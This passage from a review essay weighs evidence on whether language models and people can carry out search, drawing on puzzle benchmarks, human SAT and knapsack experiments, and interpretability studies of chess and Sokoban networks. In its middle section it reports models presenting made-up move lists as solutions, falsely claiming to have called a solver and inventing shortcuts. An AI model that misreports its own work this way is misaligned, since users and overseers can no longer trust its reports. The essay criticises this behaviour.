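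Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. Chan's *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* makes the same criticism, and it is right. The first version of the study marked models down for not solving impossible puzzles. The revised version includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs.

The three-pair puzzle does have a solution, and it is the most informative part of Apple's study on search. Six people and a boat can each be on either bank, which makes at most 128 situations, and the rules forbid many of them. A person could list all the legal ones on a sheet of paper and find a route through them. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models had seen fewer examples of this puzzle than of the Tower of Hanoi. They may be right, but a system that can search shouldn't need many examples to solve a puzzle this small.

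Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution. The prompt in the revised study requires only a sequence of moves, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, but gives no figures and admits there were too few trials for firm conclusions. This is easy to believe because the program is a textbook exercise. Lawsen's result shows that models can know the method and still fail to carry it out. But models have probably seen this program in training, as Shojaee and colleagues say in their reply to critics, so writing it doesn't show that they could have devised it.

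### Less effort on harder puzzles

Reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as puzzles grew, but Shojaee and colleagues were most surprised that the chains got shorter near the size at which the models began to fail. The models were mostly still far below their output limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini.

When Chan repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet using nine or more disks, the model wrote that the full solution would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then printed a wrong list of moves without working it out. Chan sees the shorter chains of reasoning as a sign of good judgment, since the model recognized its limits and looked for an alternative. This might explain why Claude's first mistake sometimes came earlier with twelve disks than with ten, which Shojaee and colleagues found puzzling.

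Chan is right about part of this behavior. A programmer would also give the algorithm and decline to write out a thousand moves, but wouldn't then present a made-up list of moves as the solution.

Zhao and colleagues found similar behavior with SAT formulas. Models given difficult formulas often falsely reported calling a solver, or invented a shortcut that doesn't exist. On two of the hardest tasks, o3-mini also wrote less as the problems became more complex. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the errors in 80 responses from each of three models, and a person checked a tenth of the labels. The table shows how many responses contained made-up steps or shortcuts, by the number of guesses a solver needed for the same problem.

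| Guesses a solver needed | o3-mini | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–10 | 10% | 52% | 66% |
| 10–76 | 60% | 64% | 84% |
| 76–903 | 69% | 100% | 88% |

These figures probably overstate how often models fabricate steps, because "made-up steps" included any false claim that a clause holds, and some of those claims could be ordinary mistakes. The rise with difficulty is harder to explain by mistakes alone, at least for o3-mini, though longer searches also give more opportunities for them.

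The argument from human programmers doesn't excuse a system that reports imaginary results, since people can usually tell whether they have run a solver. Such a system is also poorly suited to delegating work to a solver, because someone else has to check whether it did.

### Following steps that someone else supplies

In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for the puzzle into the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should take less work than finding one. But on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. Mirzadeh emphasizes this result when he says that the models' process isn't logical.

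One objection to the Tower of Hanoi result is that the models already knew the algorithm, so including it in the prompt gave them no new information. Shojaee and colleagues answer that Checker Jumping is less familiar and gave the same result. But the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping tries every legal move in turn and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that followed it still had to search.

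This makes the Checker Jumping result less useful as a test of following steps, but more relevant to the debate about search. The models were given a search procedure, but began to fail with four checkers of each color, a puzzle that takes 24 moves. Eight checkers on nine spaces have only 630 possible arrangements, so the models of early 2025 failed at a search small enough to do on paper, as they did with River Crossing.

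*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test of execution. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words, followed by a list of words. It had to look up each word and keep a running total. The task requires no planning or guessing, and even small models do the first step almost perfectly.

Without a chain of thought, even the best open model in the test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 words in more than half of its runs. Part of the reason was that earlier mistakes led to later ones. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier steps, the more wrong totals the record contained, the more errors the models made later. Larger models had this problem too, but reasoning models didn't.

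Chains of thought also allowed much longer runs. Without one, DeepSeek V3 couldn't complete four steps in a single response. With one, R1 completed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) completed 432 and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. The best result rose about twentyfold in the seven months between R1 and GPT-5. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, though each move may be harder than a step in this task, which is a lookup and an addition. Whatever stopped the models in Apple's study at eight disks was probably not a permanent limit of learned prediction.

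Sinha and colleagues conclude that failures in long tasks shouldn't count as failures to reason. That is fair when the model knows the steps and eventually slips, as in the Tower of Hanoi. The conclusion doesn't cover River Crossing, where models weren't given a plan and went wrong after about four crossings. The test Sinha and colleagues used also has no branches, so a model that passes it might still be bad at undoing a guess.

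### Why a steady process can look like a collapse

Even if errors are independent and equally likely at each step, success rates fall quickly as tasks get longer. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose a mechanism that would make them fall even faster. At each step of a repetitive task, attention has to pick out a few relevant tokens from many similar ones. Small inaccuracies in this selection add up over the length of the text, and when the total crosses a threshold, the model outputs a wrong token.

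Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One, r, is a rate of noise, and the other, q, is roughly the number of ways in which a wrong token can compete with the right one. With q = 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²)),

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with independent errors, choosing the error rates so that both give 50% at a length of 100.

| Length of task | Independent errors | Raju and Netrapalli's formula |
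|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

Adding two disks to the Tower of Hanoi makes the solution about four times as long. Under this formula, a model's accuracy could fall from 94% to 16% even though it used the same method throughout. The drop would look like a collapse on a graph of accuracy against the number of disks.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1. The formula fit most of the results well, including some from prompts that supplied the algorithm. It was systematically off in a few cases and failed completely in one. A variant in which the noise grows more slowly fit about as well, so the good fit doesn't establish the mechanism.

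Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation, that an unlucky random choice of token spoils long solutions. When they made R1 always take its most probable token, it still failed, slightly sooner than before. This rules out unlucky choices as the main cause, but not accumulating noise, which can make a wrong token the most probable one.

*LEAD* (2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping again, but includes the optimal strategy for both in the prompt. The model has to write each move together with the resulting position, which shows whether it chose a wrong move or chose correctly and then recorded the new position wrongly. In one condition, the model sees only the current position and produces a single move, after which the process starts afresh. Old mistakes then can't clutter the text, but the model relies on outside software to keep track of the long task. A good score in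 this condition would be little evidence that the model could manage a search by itself.

### Newer models and what the tests leave out

The tests on SAT formulas described here stop at GPT-5, but there is a more recent result for the planning puzzles. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, succeeds on Blocks World. Its chain of thought lengthened in proportion to the complexity of the plan, without the drop in effort that Apple had found in earlier models. It also did well when the researchers disguised the problem, so it probably wasn't relying on familiar wording.

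According to summaries of its chains of thought, Gemini listed the blocks it had to remove to reach each block it needed, then dealt with them in order. This method is sensible but involves little search. When the table has room for every block, a solver can always unstack everything and rebuild, using at most two moves per block. Success at Blocks World is therefore better evidence of careful planning and execution than of an ability to explore many branches and backtrack from dead ends.

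In most of the tests, someone has also done much of the thinking beforehand by recognizing the problem as one of satisfiability, choosing the variables and writing out all the rules. The menus and cookie stories leave some of the translation to the model, but they also state every rule, unlike the puzzle about ambassadors that Kautz gave GPT-4. A model could solve every formula in these tests and still be unable to notice a missing constraint.

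People would probably do better than the models that failed at a three-pair river crossing. They would probably also do better at a ten-variable formula if they knew how to backtrack and had time, so those failures count against the models. It's less clear that people would do better on formulas with 25 variables and 100 clauses, where GPT-5 got both formulas in a pair right 79% of the time. Few people have tried to solve such a formula by hand, and those who did might also miss a clause, forget to undo a guess or give up too early.

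## Experiments on people solving hard search problems

Researchers have measured how well people do at several kinds of hard search, including SAT, though claims about what people can't do often rest on a guess, such as Chan's about not being able to write out 1,023 moves without a mistake. The problems in these experiments are tiny for a solver and close in size to the ones language models failed in 2025.

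### SAT with switches and light bulbs

In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (2022), Franco, Doroc and colleagues gave 24 people random 3-SAT formulas on a laptop. Each clause appeared as a light bulb with three switches under it, one for each literal. When a participant set a variable, the bulb lit up for every clause that setting made true. Participants had to decide whether any combination of settings would light all the bulbs.

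The formulas had 10 to 35 clauses and five variables, giving 32 possible assignments. After practicing, participants worked through 64 formulas, with up to 110 seconds and 20 clicks for each. They earned 60 Australian cents per right answer. On average they took about a minute per formula and were right 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 87% excludes two people who did little better than guessing, and including them would lower it to about 84%.

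People did worse in the hard region, just as solvers need more work there. (For formulas this small, it lies near 4.8 clauses per variable.) Franco (2021), in *Computational complexity of decisions*, a doctoral thesis on the same experiment, gives the fitted statistical model, from which one can calculate a typical participant's accuracy:

| Formula | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the hard region | 94% | 97% |
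| In the hard region | 68% | 93% |

Most of the errors were therefore missed solutions. Participants who couldn't find a satisfying assignment tended to answer "no", whereas most of the models that Zhang, Chen and Chen tested classified nearly every formula as satisfiable. By the same kind of calculation, a typical participant recognized a satisfiable formula 65% of the time if it had one solution and 96% of the time if it had five.

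Hazra and colleagues found that the models that didn't reason at length also did better on problems with more solutions, which looked like a sign of guessing. The human results make that inference less secure, because someone who searches systematically but runs out of time will also do better when there are more solutions.

Franco and colleagues argue that their participants didn't just try one assignment after another. On an unsatisfiable formula, blind trial and error should take equally long whatever the clauses are. But participants clicked less when even the best assignment left more clauses unsatisfied. They may have noticed a few clauses that couldn't all be true and ruled out many assignments at once. The time they spent didn't clearly show this pattern, so the evidence from SAT is modest, but it is stronger for the traveling salesperson problem, which another 23 people worked on.

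In that task, participants had 40 seconds to decide whether a route through 20 cities could stay within a given length. They were right 85% of the time on average. A typical participant was right about 96% of the time outside the hard region and 75% inside it. In an earlier experiment on a version of the knapsack problem, 20 people had 25 seconds to decide whether some of six items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. They were right 83% of the time and also did worse in the hard region.

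The researchers used pilot tests to choose SAT and traveling salesperson problems that were neither too easy nor too hard, so these averages don't show the limits of human ability. The drop in the hard region is more informative because it appeared in a logic puzzle, a map task and an arithmetic task. This suggests that people have trouble with the search itself, not only with reading clauses or adding numbers.

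### Packing a knapsack

People do worse when they have to find the best solution. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, asked 20 people to choose the most valuable set of items that a knapsack could carry. Each participant had two attempts at each of eight problems, with four minutes per attempt. According to *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, the problems had 10 to 12 items, so each had at most 4,096 possible sets.

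Participants found the best set in 37% of attempts. Making the same number of choices at random would have succeeded in about 10%. Their final choices were still worth 97.4% of the maximum on average, compared with 85.3% for a knapsack filled at random. Payment depended on value, so participants had little reason to make sure they had found the best set. In *Not so smart?*, a later experiment on drugs that people take to improve their thinking, participants solved 50.3% of knapsack problems.

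Murawski and Bossaerts recorded each addition and removal. People tended to begin with the items with the most value for their weight, a method called the greedy algorithm, and then swapped items to improve the result. They did worse on problems where more items had to be packed before the greedy algorithm could complete the best set. They also rarely removed items they had packed early, even wrong ones, so a bad start often led to a poor result. A systematic search would have revisited those early choices, as DPLL does when it backtracks.

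Nearly a third of the people who found the best set on their first attempt failed to find it on their second, so they probably hadn't known it was the best. To know that, they would have had to show that no better set existed, which is much like proving a formula unsatisfiable.

These results support the claim that people working alone don't search exhaustively, but it is less clear that they couldn't. The knapsacks in the experiment could be filled in 1,381 ways on average. Someone who took ten seconds to write down and add up each one would need just under four hours. Participants had four minutes and almost always stopped early. Murawski and Bossaerts suggest that a written table might overcome the limits of working memory, but they didn't test this.

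### Looking ahead

Games show more directly how far people search in their heads. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a relative of tic-tac-toe in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a computer model of search to each player's moves. The model explores promising continuations, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and sometimes leaves out part of the board. It also predicted how long players thought and where they looked, which is some evidence that people search in this way.

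Thirty people played for five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about one move, and they overlooked less. They gained about 90 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to score about 63% against an opponent at their starting level. Deeper planning accounted for 36 of the points and better attention for 46. Their judgment of positions didn't improve, but among 1,000 users of a phone version, planning depth, attention and judgment all did.

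The commentary *Searching for answers* (2023) treats this as evidence in an old debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognizing patterns or from looking ahead. Newell and Simon had stressed the patterns that chess masters store, but in this simpler game, practice also made people search further ahead.

The best-fitting search depths were four to six moves, more than players reported, and the model plans the later moves only loosely. Beginners look fewer moves ahead. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* argues that people evaluate an unfamiliar game with quick, shallow simulations, and contrasts this with players who search about five moves ahead after hours of practice.

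Extra time alone may not make people reliable searchers. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, those with more time planned further ahead but didn't play better. Their model suggests that these players also overlooked more, which canceled out the benefit of planning further ahead.

### Following a procedure

The Tower of Hanoi requires no search if the player knows the rule, so it could show how reliably people follow instructions. Psychologists mostly use it for other purposes. In *Different delayed consequences of attaining a plateau phase*, 26 undergraduates practiced for about 15 minutes on a four-disk puzzle, which takes 15 moves. *Cognitive representation of “musical fractals”* describes a version in which participants had to solve each puzzle mentally before touching a disk. Solving a small tower doesn't show that someone is following a procedure,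 because players may simply choose moves that make the tower look more like the goal, as *Child-Robot Collaborative Problem-Solving and the Importance of Child's Voluntary Interaction* notes.

Schiller's blindfolded record shows that a person can solve the puzzle with ten disks. With real disks, a solver following the rule needs very little memory, because almost everything they need to know is visible on the pegs. At three seconds per move, ten disks would take 51 minutes. Writing out the moves without disks, as Chan imagined doing, is harder because the writer also has to keep track of the position.

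The best evidence on teaching people a rule comes from Sudoku. In *Systematic human learning and generalization from a brief tutorial with explanatory feedback*, Nam and McClelland (2021) taught a technique called the hidden single. If a row needs a 3 and all but one of its empty cells share a column or box with a 3 already on the board, the 3 must go in the remaining cell. This is DPLL's rule for a clause with one literal left, applied to the clause "the first cell is 3, or the second cell is 3, and so on".

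The researchers turned away 1,714 of 1,985 people because they already had some ability or experience with Sudoku. The other 271 followed a tutorial on one puzzle and then had 25 practice puzzles with unlimited attempts. After every wrong answer, they read an explanation of why it was wrong. By the end of practice, 88 of them met the researchers' standard for having learned the technique. Most of the others narrowed each puzzle down to two digits and chose between them, so they were right about half the time.

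Those who learned the technique did so quickly. Half of them were consistently accurate from the third practice puzzle on, and 90% by the tenth. They then did well on puzzles with different digits, different positions, and columns in place of rows. Most could describe a valid method, and those who could were more accurate on the new puzzles. The learners generalized much better than Qwen2.5-14B did between formulas and cookie stories.

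After 25 puzzles with explanations, 183 adults still hadn't mastered a one-step deduction, and nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. A critic therefore can't treat a model's failure on a small logic problem as decisive evidence against its general intelligence. But the tutorial deliberately avoided stating the rule in general terms, and some of the 183 did well later in the experiment. Plain instruction might well have taught many more of them. The experiment also tested only one deduction, so it doesn't show how many people could learn to guess and backtrack.

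### The same puzzles for people and models

In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave the same puzzles to 521 people and to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The five kinds of puzzle included Sudoku, mazes, and placing rooks on a board so that none attacks another. Each puzzle had several right answers and was easy enough for both people and models to solve reliably. The experiment therefore shows what is difficult for each, but not whether people or models fail first.

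The researchers measured difficulty for people by the time they took and for models by the length of their chains of thought. Within each kind of puzzle, the ones that took people longer also tended to take the models more reasoning, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all the puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. The arithmetic puzzles, in which solvers had to make 24 from four numbers, took people the longest and the models the least reasoning. Mazes took the models the most reasoning but took people less time than average.

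*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, an earlier study, found closer agreement. It reports that the length of a model's chain of thought predicts people's reaction times both within and across tasks. MIT News covered the paper's publication in November 2025 and wrote that the problems that need the most processing from reasoning models are "the very same problems" that people need time for. Hu and Wang (2026) examined six reasoning tasks in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* and found that the match between models and people didn't depend on how much effort they told the models to spend.

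The two sets of results can both be right, since they come from different tasks and models. Puzzles that need more steps take longer for anyone who has to carry them out, which may explain why, among puzzles of the same kind, the same ones are harder for people and models. But the time a single step takes can differ greatly between kinds of puzzle. People are slow at arithmetic, for example, but quick to see a path through a maze. So even if larger formulas are harder for both people and models, the two may fail for different reasons.

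On Sudoku, people's choices were spread almost evenly over the right answers, while GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always gave the same one. Reflecting a Sudoku or Minesweeper board changed which answers the models gave but made little difference to people. A solver that scans the board in a fixed order and stops at the first answer it finds would be expected to behave as the models did, though Wang and colleagues didn't establish what the models were doing. Part of the difference in variety comes from comparing many people with repeated runs of one model. A single person who solved the same Sudoku a hundred times might also give the same answer nearly every time.

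### Competence and performance

Someone who has an ability but fails for lack of time or memory should succeed once they have enough of both. A tester can therefore check whether a failure reflects a lack of competence or only a limit on performance by removing the supposed obstacle and leaving the rest of the task unchanged.

Researchers mostly haven't run this test on people solving hard search problems. Murawski and Bossaerts proposed a written table but didn't provide one. Van Opheusden and colleagues did vary the time, and play didn't improve. In the Sudoku experiment, many people failed despite unlimited time to practice, because they lacked a valid method. So the usual explanation, that people understand search and only run out of memory and time, is plausible but not well tested. It probably holds for programmers who have learned to backtrack, but it may not hold for a random adult.

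A fair comparison has to match the conditions as well. Millière and Rathkopf's call for similar demands on people and models is harder to meet than it sounds, as the SAT experiment shows:

| What people had | What a model would need for a fair comparison |
|---|---|
| Instructions and a practice session | The same instructions and some practice formulas |
| A screen that displayed the current assignment and lit up satisfied clauses | A program that reports which clauses hold after each change |
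| 110 seconds and 20 clicks | A limit on tokens and 20 changes to the assignment |
| Payment for right answers | A prompt that makes clear that accuracy matters |
| Two people near 50% left out of the average | The same treatment for models that appear not to understand the task |

The lit bulbs are the most important difference in this comparison because they spared people from checking clauses, which DeepSeek R1 had to do itself and sometimes got wrong. But R1 had more help with memory, since it could reread everything it had written, while the screen didn't record which assignments a participant had already tried.

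It also matters which people set the standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains a scoring change in a benchmark made of games. The score originally compared each test taker with the second-best human result on each level, which rewarded lucky runs. The new standard reflects more typical play. In the argument from human programmers, a few experts are enough to show that people can do something, but nearly everyone would have to succeed to show that every generally intelligent system can do it.

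The human results also change how much a failure counts against general intelligence. In the earlier example, one failure divided the odds of general intelligence by 18, on the assumption that intelligent systems fail a small formula only 5% of the time. But people missed about 32% of the satisfiable formulas in the hard region, even with only five variables. At that rate, one failure divides the odds by less than 3. Because people were working under time pressure, this lower figure applies only to a model under similar pressure.

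### What people could do on paper

The SAT and knapsack experiments didn't teach people a search procedure and then give them paper and a free afternoon to use it. We can estimate what people could do under these conditions from the bound in Pan and colleagues' experiments, if we assume that the bound also holds beyond 20 variables and that a person takes one minute to write each literal and update the clauses.

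| Variables | Maximum number of steps | Time needed | Chance of no slips if 99.9% of steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 139 | 2.3 hours | 87% |
| 20 | 485 | 8 hours | 62% |
| 50 | 6,400 | 107 hours | 0.2% |
| 100 | 205,000 | 3,400 hours | almost 0 |

Nobody has measured how accurate people are at this, and 99.9% may be too high. But many mistakes are harmless, and a person can check an assignment against the clauses in a few minutes and resume the search if the assignment fails.

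On these assumptions, the premise that people working alone fail at exhaustive search is true for random formulas with 100 variables in the hard region, and very likely true for those with 50. With ten variables, it is true of someone working in their head or against the clock, but probably false of someone who knows DPLL and has paper and an afternoon. People who make the argument tend to overlook this ability to carry out a procedure slowly and reliably on paper. If they use the argument to excuse a reasoning model's failure at ten variables, they need to show that people fail under those conditions too.

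## Whether trained networks search internally

Training favors whatever weights predict best, and for some problems the best predictor may be a network that searches internally. If training can produce such a network, learned prediction can include search, even though the dispute is framed as a choice between the two.

A right answer doesn't show whether a network has learned to search. The network may instead have learned a shortcut, meaning a pattern that goes with the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. If a network is trained on answers from a program that searches, which researchers call distillation, it may learn to reproduce those answers without searching, but it may also learn to search.

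### NeuroSAT

In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained a network called NeuroSAT on millions of random formulas with 10 to 40 variables. The only feedback for each formula was whether it was satisfiable. The training data contained no satisfying assignments or examples of search.

NeuroSAT keeps a list of 128 numbers for every literal and every clause. In each round, every clause collects messages from its literals and updates its numbers. Every literal then does the same with messages from the clauses that contain it and from its own negation. The messages are also lists of numbers, and training determines what they contain. After 26 rounds, the network turns each literal's numbers into a score and averages the scores to predict whether the formula is satisfiable. It applies the same learned rules to every literal and clause, so it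 can run on formulas of any size and for any number of rounds.

Selsam and colleagues chose training data that made shortcuts difficult. They added random clauses to a formula until it became unsatisfiable, then negated one literal in the last clause to make a satisfiable version. With 40 variables, each formula has almost 200 clauses, and the two differ in one literal out of about a thousand.

On new formulas with 40 variables, NeuroSAT was right 85% of the time (96% for unsatisfiable formulas and 73% for satisfiable ones). When it solved a formula, the scores weakly favored "unsatisfiable" for several rounds, and then almost all of them switched to a confident "satisfiable". At that point the literals' numbers formed two clusters. Setting the literals in one cluster to true and those in the other to false, or the reverse, satisfied every clause in 70% of the satisfiable formulas. So when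 NeuroSAT correctly answered "satisfiable", it had nearly always found a solution, which is much stronger evidence of search than the correct answer alone.

Testing a network on larger formulas than it was trained on can show whether it has learned a procedure that generalizes. NeuroSAT solved under 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables in the usual 26 rounds, and 25% when given four times as many. Extra rounds would be unlikely to help a network that only recognized superficial features. NeuroSAT also found solutions to 85% of 4,888 formulas that encoded problems about small graphs, such as coloring their points, though it had not trained on such problems.

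NeuroSAT resembles local search more than DPLL. Given an unsatisfiable formula, it keeps searching indefinitely and never proves that there is no solution. It is also far less reliable than an ordinary solver. But it learned to search through training, without its designers writing a search procedure.

Selsam and colleagues trained a second version of the same design on formulas in which every unsatisfiable case contained one of three small contradictions. This version, unlike the first, apparently recognized those contradictions instead of searching, and it classified 100% of the test formulas correctly. The researchers found no evidence that it could prove other formulas unsatisfiable.

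### Chess without search at run time

A chess engine usually examines many possible continuations before it moves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, asked how well a network could play without this search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. The 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of about 24 years of computing on one machine. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The transformer plays by scoring each legal move and picking the best.

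On the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the gap: the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, people resign lost positions while programs play on, and programs may punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also compared the network with AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which combine neural networks with tree search.

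| Player | Searches while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's position-judging network alone | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with tree search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's position-judging network alone | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with tree search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

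Memorization can't explain these results, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. The network learned to judge new positions well enough to replace a good deal of search. Search still helped, adding 478 points to AlphaZero's rating and 440 to Leela's.

The network played without search, with one exception. In clearly won games, it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing, so when its top five moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99%, the researchers let Stockfish confirm this and choose among them. Stockfish's help can't explain how the network reached winning positions, but it helped convert them into wins.

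Stockfish's search produced the answers used to train the network in the study. The study therefore shows that a network can compress the results of a great deal of search into quick judgments, but not that it could have acquired those judgments if nothing had ever searched. This limits the study's value as evidence for prediction over search. A similar limit applies to Newell and Simon's chess masters, since some of the patterns they recognize presumably came from years of working out variations.

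### Look-ahead inside Leela

Ruoss and colleagues didn't examine how their network judges a move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined how the network that suggests moves in Leela chooses them. They turned off the tree search, leaving a transformer that picks a move in one pass through 15 layers. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Someone who finds the knight move by looking ahead must already have the rook move in mind.

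To test whether Leela's network represents the later move, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal numbers. The probe identified White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it.

An intervention can show that it does. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered board where a different move was best. They then copied the numbers for one square from the altered run into the original one. Replacing the numbers for the square where White's second move would land had an unusually large effect. In one of the later layers, the average effect was equivalent to lowering the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%, compared with 37% for the most influential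 of the unrelated squares. They also cut a single attention link, out of about 1.5 million, that carries information from this square to the one where the first move lands. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18% or lower.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, but Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found some evidence that it does. In puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares involved in one often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found weak signs of information about the seventh move ahead, counting both players' moves. One attention link mattered most in puzzles where the opponent captured the piece that moved first, but it mattered much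 less in other puzzles, so the network may have several specialized routines and no general search.

Leela's network was also distilled, since its developers trained it on the results of tree searches by an earlier version of Leela. A distilled network can therefore look ahead internally, and Jenner and colleagues suggest that Ruoss and colleagues' network may do so too.

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose after each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer favored the right move but the final output was wrong. Jenner and colleagues' methods showed look-ahead in these puzzles too. The later layers tended to replace sacrifices and attacks with safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the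 network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

This adjustment isn't a clean test of look-ahead, because 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and anything that made the network play more boldly would probably help. With the adjustment, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles in another set that no layer had solved before. Still, the study gives a concrete example of the difference between competence and performance. A network may contain a search procedure that its answers don't always follow, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that it has none.

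### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Researchers at DeepMind designed a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress and no search program to imitate. The network is therefore a better test than Leela of whether training alone can produce planning.

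In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for every square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they changed when one turned out to be blocked. The researchers could also steer the network's play by editing these internal plans.

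In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), probes predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Giving the network six extra rounds of computation before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%, and its plans became longer and more accurate during those rounds. Without them, it often walked in circles at the start of a level, although every step carried a penalty. Making it wait six steps first removed about 75% of this early circling. Training had apparently favored circling because it gave the network more time to compute a plan.

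The same study shows why probe results need to be checked with interventions. One probe predicted which box the player would push next about as well as another predicted the player's own movements. But editing the network's numbers to change the predicted box altered its actions to match in at most 15% of cases, while edits to the predicted direction of a box worked in up to 82.5%.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the planning process through the network's weights. The network has separate grids of numbers for movements in different directions. In a grid for moving right, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there should go right. Certain weights extend a route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase its last steps so that another route can replace it.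 When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, estimating their outcomes and choosing the best. It found no sign that the network assigned values to competing plans, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search. The later study found that the numbers along a route behave somewhat like such values. The network also has the main elements of explicit search: it generates candidate routes, removes those that run into obstacles and tries others. Unlike DPLL, it keeps no record that would let it rule out every alternative.

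Larger levels gave mixed results. The original network could handle only 10-by-10 boards, so the researchers replaced its output stage. It then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both directions. On simple zigzag corridors, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 on, however long it ran. In the 2025 study, however, multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4 allowed the network to solve a 40-by-40 level. Success on larger problems is good evidence of a general procedure, but a network can fail on them because its procedure is badly tuned, not only because it lacks one.

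NeuroSAT and the Sokoban network are evidence that training can produce search without engineers building it in. Engineers did make learning easier by giving both networks a layout that matches the problem and a loop that can run repeatedly. A language model receives text and has a fixed number of layers for each token, so these results don't show that training on text would also produce search.

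### Teaching transformers to search

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the next step on a path through a graph. The task is equivalent to a simple kind of proof. Suppose mammals are warm-blooded, warm-blooded animals can shiver, and Alice is a mammal. The next step in proving that Alice can shiver is to show that she is warm-blooded. Statements that lead elsewhere, such as "mammals have fur", make the task difficult.

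Performance depended heavily on the training data. A transformer trained on ordinary random graphs, where the goal was usually only one or two steps away, did badly when it had to look further ahead. Saparov and colleagues then built a balanced set of graphs in which simple shortcuts didn't help and long paths were as common as short ones. After 883 million examples, a six-layer transformer was almost perfect on new graphs with up to 41 points.

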